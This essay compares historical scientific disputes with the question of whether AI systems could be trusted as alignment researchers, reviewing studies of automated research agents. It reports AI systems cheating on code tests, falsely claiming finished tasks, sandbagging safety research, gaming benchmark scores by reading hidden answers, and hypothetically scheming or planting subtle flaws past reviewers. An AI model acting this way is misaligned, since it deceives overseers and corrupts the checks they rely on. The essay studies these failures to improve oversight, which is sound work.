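In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that learned from examples. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and gives a positive answer if the total exceeds a threshold. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, prominent AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved strict limits on what such a network could do.

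A perceptron with one layer cannot, for example, learn to answer yes only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It needs a threshold of at least zero to answer no when both are off, and each weight must exceed that threshold for it to answer yes when either input is on alone. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the network wrongly answers yes when both are on. Networks with more layers can solve this problem, but Minsky and Papert doubted that extending the perceptron would produce useful results.

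Their book contributed to a long decline in funding and interest. A few researchers continued, including Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and, from the early 1970s, Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, an effective way to train networks with several layers. Many AI researchers remained skeptical until 2012, 43 years after the book, when a network built by Hinton and two students won a photograph-recognition contest. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Other researchers could see the advantage at once because all entrants were tested on the same images and scored the same way.

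The critics' proof was correct, but they expected too little of larger networks. Supporters also made bad predictions. In 1958 the US Navy, which was funding Rosenblatt, said it expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. In the 2000s Hinton argued for training deep networks on unlabeled data first, but the winning network of 2012 did not need this step.

### Phrenology, N-rays and gravitational waves

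In the best-known cases, the discredited researchers had better credentials than most of the vindicated ones. Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, was a skilled anatomist who made real discoveries about the brain. Around 1800 he claimed that the brain contained separate organs for different traits, and that the shape of the skull showed how large each one was. If a peaceful man had a large organ for fighting, phrenologists could say that some other organ restrained it.

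In the 1820s the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and did not find the organs Gall had proposed. Most scientists had abandoned phrenology by the middle of the century, though it stayed popular with the public for decades. Flourens wrongly concluded that the higher brain works as a single unit, but in 1861 Paul Broca linked damage in one region to the loss of speech. Scientists still accept Gall's general idea that different parts of the brain do different things, but not his organs or his method of reading skulls.

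René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected them by watching for a faint light to brighten slightly. Dozens of scientists, mostly in France, reported seeing the effect, but prominent physicists in Britain and Germany could not see it. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory, where Blondlot was using an aluminum prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and reading their positions in the dark. Wood secretly removed the prism, and Blondlot went on reporting the same positions. Wood published his account that September, and most physicists outside France soon lost interest. Blondlot never accepted that he was wrong, and he later declined a test of whether he could tell which of several sealed boxes contained a source of the rays.

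Joseph Weber reported in 1969 that gravitational waves had simultaneously shaken large aluminum cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago. He had founded the field, and his early work had helped lead to the maser, a forerunner of the laser. Other physicists calculated that waves this strong would mean the galaxy was losing mass at an implausible rate. Collins began interviewing the scientists involved in 1972, at the peak of the controversy.

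By 1975 several groups had built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were worse than his. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether there were gravitational waves to detect, but they could not be sure a detector was good until they knew whether it should be finding any. Collins later called this problem the experimenter's regress. Physicists partly escaped it by sending artificial pulses of known strength into their detectors to check that the pulses registered. They also found mistakes in Weber's work. For example, he reported signals that matched those from another group's detector, but he had overlooked a four-hour difference between the two sets of recorded times. Most of his colleagues had stopped believing him about six years after his announcement, although he kept claiming detections, including in a 1996 paper that they ignored.

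### A biologist who was right about some things

The American biologist Lynn Margulis has a mixed record. In 1967, as a young researcher, she published a paper arguing that mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plants, descend from free-living bacteria that larger cells had taken in. About fifteen journals rejected the paper before one published it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, biologists found that the genetic sequences of mitochondria and chloroplasts closely resemble those of bacteria.

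Margulis also claimed that the whiplike tails that propel some cells came from bacteria, but biologists have found no good evidence for this. Later she questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. An outsider who knew she had been right about mitochondria might have trusted her on these subjects too. Credentials and past success are facts about a person, so they could not have shown which of her claims to believe.

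### Which cues pointed the right way

A cue pointed the right way if it would have led an outsider during the dispute to favor a researcher who was right or doubt one who was wrong. In the table, "prediction" means whether events or other people's experiments came out as the claim implied. The table leaves out Margulis because her cues pointed the right way for some of her claims and the wrong way for others.

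| Researcher and date | Credentials | Endorsement | Prediction | Success elsewhere | Openness to tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis, about 1850 | Wrong | Mixed | Right | No record | Mixed |
| Wegener, about 1926 | Wrong | Wrong | Mixed | Right | Right |
| Marshall and Warren, about 1985 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | No record | Right |
| Neural network researchers, about 1975 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No record | Right |
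| Gall, about 1820 | Wrong | Mixed | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Blondlot, early 1904 | Wrong | Mixed | Right | Wrong | Mixed |
| Weber, about 1974 | Wrong | Mixed | Right | Wrong | Mixed |

Several entries are debatable, and knowing how the disputes ended makes some evidence look clearer than it was. Judging experts by their predictions worked best, succeeding in five of the seven cases. It would have misled an outsider about neural networks because 1970s computers were too slow, and datasets too small, to show what large networks could do. An idea about powerful AI systems could fail on today's models for a similar reason.

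Openness to tests was an imperfect sign that an expert was right. Blondlot and Weber were both wrong, yet Blondlot let Wood into his laboratory and Weber compared data with a group that later exposed his error. Semmelweis was right but held back his best results for more than a decade.

How people responded to a bad result was often more informative than the result itself. When the death rate rose late in 1847, Semmelweis changed his theory. The new version implied that washing hands between patients would save lives, and deaths then fell, though the change might have looked like an excuse when he made it. When phrenologists brought in a second organ to explain a failure, they made no new prediction that could have been wrong. An outsider who can't judge a theory can still ask whether its latest revision has passed a test that the old version would have failed.

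### The outsiders nobody remembers

The side with better credentials was wrong in all seven cases, but this doesn't show that credentials are useless. Disputes in which the eminent side was wrong make better stories, so historians write about them. When an eminent specialist correctly dismisses a bad idea, usually nobody remembers the idea or the person who proposed it.

Suppose leading specialists reject claims from 1,000 outsiders, and ten of the claims are right. Historians later write about all ten outsiders who were right and ten of the 990 who were wrong. Someone who used these histories to estimate the chance that a rejected outsider was right would get 50 percent, when the true figure is 1 percent.

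The same selection affects the other cues. Many researchers whose claims were wrong have also had papers rejected, met with hostility from specialists and kept working for decades, so a researcher with this history is not much more likely to be right. To estimate how often rejected claims turn out to be correct, someone would have to list many of them before the outcomes were known and then follow every one. The historical cases can show that a cue is fallible and how disputes end, but not how often the cue works.

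### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea without hand-picking famous disputes. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, then compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

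After a scientist died, publications by people who had never worked with them rose by 8.6 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while publications by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent. Most of the additional work came from researchers new to the subfield. The increase was about 38 percent for papers that later ranked in the most-cited 1 percent, while the number of rarely cited papers did not clearly change.

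The scientists had not generally kept rivals out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three had sat on the panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. There was weaker evidence that newcomers were less likely to enter a subfield where the scientist's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions.

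Little visible opposition to a famous researcher therefore does not mean that everyone agrees, because some potential critics may have chosen to work on something else. But the study does not show that the eminent scientists were wrong. The newcomers mostly added new ideas without overturning old ones, and citations measure influence rather than truth. Earlier studies also found little evidence that established scientists are slower to accept major new theories. Geologists, for example, accepted plate tectonics within about a decade, too quickly for deaths to explain the change.

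The findings may not apply to other kinds of research. Azoulay and colleagues note that a few dominant scientists might help a new field by giving it shared assumptions and methods. They could not test this, so the study does not show whether alignment research would benefit from stronger or weaker leaders.

### What ended the disputes

Different kinds of event persuaded the skeptics. Doctors cured ulcers with antibiotics, and neural networks won a contest that their critics considered fair. Geologists and biologists found physical evidence in magnetic stripes and genetic sequences that the rival theories could not easily explain. Wood secretly changed the apparatus to show that Blondlot's observations did not depend on the rays, and other physicists repeated Weber's experiment and found nothing. Phrenology lost its scientific support gradually, without a comparable turning point.

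Alignment researchers can safely use some of these methods. They can test on current models whether a technique does what its inventor claims, and they can change the setup without telling the inventor, as Wood did. Such tests are better at exposing bad methods than at showing that a method will work on later models. If a supposed lie detector gives the same readings after someone secretly disconnects it from the model, nobody should trust it on a more capable system.

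Alignment researchers cannot safely run the decisive test of many of their claims, which would be to give a very capable system real power. Bowkis and colleagues warn that researchers also cannot count on correcting a mistake afterward. Mistakes at the Vienna clinic were terrible for patients, but staff could still correct them. The clinic's death rate rose to 9.1 percent in 1854, when staff may have been neglecting handwashing, and fell again in later years.

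Geology gives more reason for hope. Scientists accepted that continents move before they could measure the movement directly, because magnetic stripes on the seafloor matched a pattern that one theory predicted and its rivals did not. Alignment researchers might find similar evidence, such as a pattern across generations of models that only one theory had predicted. But the stripes recorded past movement, and a pattern in existing models would be evidence about future ones only if researchers had good reason to expect the same causes to keep operating.

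Disputes can also last longer when experts lack access to evidence. According to Milsom, Oreskes argued in a 2025 lecture that the main pieces of plate tectonics were already in place in the 1930s, and blamed military secrecy for part of the delay in establishing the theory. AI companies likewise keep many of their models' training details and internal test results private, so an observation that could settle a dispute about alignment might already exist without either side having seen it.

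## Whether an AI could be credited as an alignment expert

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and Joe Carlsmith both see it as a milestone for an AI system to do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people need only a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith's standard is an AI that performs every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. These tasks include judging whether many separate results add up to a workable plan, which is much harder to test than writing code.

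Someone who credits a system with expertise could mean that a particular piece of its work is good, that it reliably produces good work, or that people should act on its conclusions without checking them. Leike reports that Claude models have passed the research brainstorming interview of Anthropic's alignment team since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In the same essay, Leike lists that model among those with worrying habits because it often cheated to get code past its tests. People should therefore have read its code before accepting it, even though its ideas were good enough to pass the interview.

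Goldman's definition of an objective expert requires the ability to answer new questions, so one good paper is not enough to qualify a person or a system. Reliability alone does not justify deference either, because a reliable system may not always try, as OpenAI found when a model did weaker work on safety research. Deference should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A team could sensibly let a system that is right 95 percent of the time choose tomorrow's experiment, but not let it approve the release of a model that could not be withdrawn afterward.

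### Checking work and producing it

Leike's case for delegating alignment research rests on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written at OpenAI, Leike gives several examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Writing a machine learning paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77 percent of their decisions, though most of that agreement was about which papers to reject. Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, human research would be in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else.

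Leike also names exceptions. A deceptive AI system could plant a flaw in training code by controlling only the code's random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could also be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, takes the opposite view in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that people who delegate alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position. They might misunderstand its answers. They could not train it to reason like an expert,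 because they would reward bad reasoning that they mistook for good. Trial and error would not help, because they would not notice when they had failed. He recommends that the client learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial understanding to help.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Leike compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether a given person can check the work at all. A mathematician may need a day to check a proof that took a year to find, but someone who has never studied mathematics could not check it even in a year. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay similarly thinks delegation could achieve something if people moved one step at a time and reflected on each proposal, but warns that a reckless company might ask its own AI for a plan and get a reckless one.

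Neither has changed position much since. In January 2026, Leike still expected researchers to understand the work of a human-level system, because alignment is their own field. But he admitted that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025, and did not know why. He thinks such tasks may matter less than people fear, since decisions that need research taste take up very little of his team's time. In the annual update *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth accepts that people may have to delegate some work to AI if there is little time, but still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because people have to distinguish real progress from "slop", work that only looks good. *Anti-slop interventions* quotes Wentworth's account of how this could end, with a company adopting a false solution, using its AI to build better AI, and discovering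 the mistake too late.

Carlsmith's distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it suggests a partial way around Wentworth's objection. People accept a calculator's answer without redoing the sum because they know how the device works and how it has performed. They could likewise study an AI researcher's training, its internal workings and its behavior in situations that appear unmonitored. This would help most with conceptual work, which Carlsmith expects to be hardest to evaluate directly. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he proposes first automating the research that people can evaluate, then using it to help with the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching the milestone will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test by experiment.

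One critic objected that people can check an AI's claim that an argument is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty arises outside alignment, since a developer who asks an AI for better model designs also can't know which ones it failed to suggest. That is true, but a developer who misses a better design loses some efficiency, while one who misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous system.

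Joshua Clymer considers when people could hand alignment research over to AI entirely. *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) begins with the objection that a system will repeat its trainers' mistakes if they train it to do research they can't do themselves. Grading its work may not help much. In 2021, many people could not tell whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would advance, and an AI's arguments might leave them just as unsure. Clymer answers that the system could correct the errors it inherits from its trainers, provided it can improve its beliefs as well as the best human researchers can and reports its conclusions faithfully.

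A critic asked how this would work if an organization whose forecasts rested on social conformity trained an AI only on its own writing. The AI would have to conclude that its trainers' central belief was groundless, and the trainers would have to keep rewarding it as it did. Clymer's conditions for a handover are reasonable, but an outsider still needs a way to check whether a system meets them.

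### How mistakes could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a system could seem to meet such conditions and still mislead everyone, even if it didn't intend to. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to study the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is low enough, the company uses that model to assess its successor. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming and do not sabotage it.

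Developers train AI systems to produce research that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Suppose a system writes 100 reports, of which 50 are sound, 40 have obvious flaws and ten have subtle ones. Reviewers catch only the obvious flaws, so they approve 60 reports, ten of which are wrong. Training then removes the obvious flaws, and reviewers approve all 100 reports. If all 40 obviously flawed reports became sound, ten of the approved reports are wrong. If half became sound and the other half acquired subtle flaws, 30 are wrong. The approval rate is 100 percent in both cases, so reviewers can't tell from it whether training made approved reports more or less reliable.

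Reviewers may also miss mistakes unlike human ones, such as the test file whose name revealed its purpose. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues, so even the wording of a test might reveal that it is a test. Later, a correct solution might depend on concepts that people can't follow, so they couldn't tell it from an incorrect one. The number of reports adds to the pressure on reviewers to hurry.

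Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 percent of samples. The testers could measure this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often models misjudge what an experiment implies about a future system.

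### Ten papers with one assumption

The last part of the argument is about combining individually correct results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave, such as the idea that training mainly selects one of the characters a model learned to imitate from text. A company that treats the papers as independent will be too confident.

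They give no numbers, but a simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the company initially estimates a 20 percent chance that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a test that the model passed. A model that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming model passes half the time if the assumption behind the test is true, and every time if it is false. Each assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false.

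If the ten tests rely on ten unrelated assumptions, a scheming model passes each one with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, and all ten with probability 0.55^10, or about 0.0025. Passing all ten then lowers the chance that a model is scheming to 0.06 percent. If all ten tests rely on one assumption, a scheming model passes them all with probability 0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The chance that a model that passes them all is scheming is then 2.5 percent, about 40 times higher.

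Ninety more papers with the same assumption would lower that figure only to 2.4 percent, while a single paper with an unrelated assumption would lower it to 1.4 percent. An AI system that can produce a thousand papers a week therefore adds little to a safety assessment unless somebody can tell which of them depend on the same assumptions.

Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would remove errors due to chance, but every replication would keep the shared assumption. Safety engineers have a better tool, a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which, with probabilities attached, but it works only for dependencies someone has noticed. The company could also base its assessment on a few key papers, though it would then have to trust whoever selected them.

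Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists did about the aether. Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's authors, answered this objection in a response to Leike that also appears in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He thinks people can trust human science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, not because individual scientists have excellent judgment. A field that relied on one model, or a few similar ones, would lose this protection. Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones supports this, though those judges were classifying sentences, not doing research. Reviewers would also have to check crisp tasks, not just fuzzy ones, because crisp work involves many small judgments.

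Another reply is that every science has to solve these problems, so companies that want to automate biology or engineering will pay for better ways to evaluate research. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that this may not be enough, because alignment may lack tasks where people can safely learn from the outcome.

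Bowkis and colleagues describe how a research program could fail without anyone noticing. The arithmetic of shared assumptions is hard to dispute, but they have not shown that such a failure is likely. In particular, their claim that reviewers will find AI errors harder to spot than human ones is a prediction, which researchers could test by comparing the two on the same research questions.

### What AI systems have achieved so far

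The best-known success so far is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Their agents worked on a small version of the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and researchers try to train a stronger model on those labels without passing on the mistakes. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 80 percent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 percent has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75.

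Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but worsened the coding results. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

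Human researchers chose both the problem and the measure. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure, that most alignment problems are not like this, and that the result does not make models general-purpose alignment scientists. The measure came from a 2023 paper that Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the study's authors, had helped write. A theorist of agents could accept the 0.97 score and still deny that the AI agents had made progress on alignment, arguing that a weak model making honest errors is a poor stand-in for people supervising a system that may be hiding something.

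The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a math question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model's labels. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues caught and disqualified these entries, but they say none of them had predicted the tricks. On a problem without a score, they would have had to notice such shortcuts by reading the research.

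A follow-up study covered more of alignment teams' everyday work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, such as flattering users or stating things they knew to be false. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and mostly worked in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the behavior. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours.

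That comparison gave the agents an advantage. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On problems like these, experienced researchers' sense of direction had no detectable benefit in this study. Humans had again chosen the benchmarks, though, and Chen and colleagues recommend that division of labor. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

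In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Companies would want to use AI researchers in a similar way, with one model improving its successor. The audit covered only failures that people already knew to look for.

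A system that succeeds on chosen benchmarks is not always useful to researchers. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact built an automated system to speed up its own work. In *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), the team reports that the system did not help much with this, though it provided good examples of how such systems fail.

These results justify crediting current systems with good work, and with some reliability at improving scores on a measure that people have chosen and protected from tampering. They are much weaker evidence about whether the same systems could choose the measure.

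### When schools disagree about the candidate

In 2022, Leike noted that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. He asked whether it would count if an AI wrote papers on the theory of agents that researchers in that area considered progress. The answer depends on how many schools of alignment research have to approve the work.

Suppose three schools each mark the work of four AI systems out of ten, and the pass mark is 7. A regulator could require a pass from every school, accept a pass from any school, or average the marks.

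| System | Theorists of agents | Trainers of current models | Interpretability researchers | Passes with every school | Passes with any school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 8 | Yes | Yes | 7.7 (pass) |
| B | 6 | 10 | 9 | No | Yes | 8.3 (pass) |
| C | 2 | 10 | 8 | No | Yes | 6.7 (fail) |
| D | 9 | 2 | 3 | No | Yes | 4.7 (fail) |

Requiring every school's approval gives each school a veto. System B fails because the theorists scored it one point too low, although its average is higher than A's. The rule would probably also disqualify many leading human researchers, whose work other schools consider irrelevant. A regulator who adopted the rule should first apply it to those researchers, to avoid demanding more of an AI than of any person. Even unanimous approval doesn't prove expertise, since all three schools may share a mistake.

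If any one school's approval is enough, all four systems are credited as experts, including D, which two schools consider incompetent. The rule also rewards anyone who founds a school with low standards. It makes sense for deciding whose work to read, because a reader loses only some time if the school was wrong, but it is a poor rule for deciding whose safety assessment to act on.

The result of averaging depends on who counts as a school. If the trainers of current models split into two groups that give identical marks, C's average rises to 7.5 and it passes, although nobody has changed their mind about C. Unequal weights raise the same problem, since D passes if the theorists' marks count for 70 percent and the other two schools' for 15 percent each. To defend any set of weights, the regulator would need evidence about which school judges best, and the schools dispute that evidence too.

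A regulator could avoid some of this by giving narrower credit. It could report that researchers who train models and researchers who study their internal workings rate C highly, but that theorists of agents do not, rather than certify C as an alignment expert. That would be enough for a company that wanted help with training. Someone deciding whether to release a far more capable system could ask the theorists what C had missed.

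### Tests with known answers

With better evidence, the choice of rule could matter less. In the test that Bowkis and colleagues propose with non-specialist supervisors, the important figure is how much bad work the supervisors approve. Suppose specialists find serious flaws in 20 of 40 analyses. If non-specialists approve eight of the flawed ones on their own and three with AI help, the help has improved their judgment. If they approve 14 with help, it has made them easier to fool, even if they feel more confident.

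Their other test has a system continue a finished research project. It needs a better standard than agreement with the human team, because the team may have missed a better route. In a fairer version, judges who know how the project ended would rate the next steps proposed by the system and by the team, without knowing who proposed them. That would come closer to testing research judgment than measuring agreement does, since a system can increase agreement by imitating the team.

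Neither test shows whether a system can combine results that might all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by having agents predict sets of related events, where treating the events as independent would produce a bad score. They also suggest a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The first team knows where the errors are, so the organizers can count the ones the second team missed. But the errors an AI hides when told to may differ from those an honest system makes by accident.

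Chen and colleagues propose a test that could provide checkable answers about alignment itself. Researchers would give a system everything people knew about one generation of models and ask it to predict which new kinds of misbehavior appeared in the next. They could check its predictions against past generations now and against new ones as they appear. A system that predicted well over several generations would have shown some understanding of how models change as they become more capable, which is close to what the schools disagree about. However, the record would include only the failures that somebody eventually noticed.
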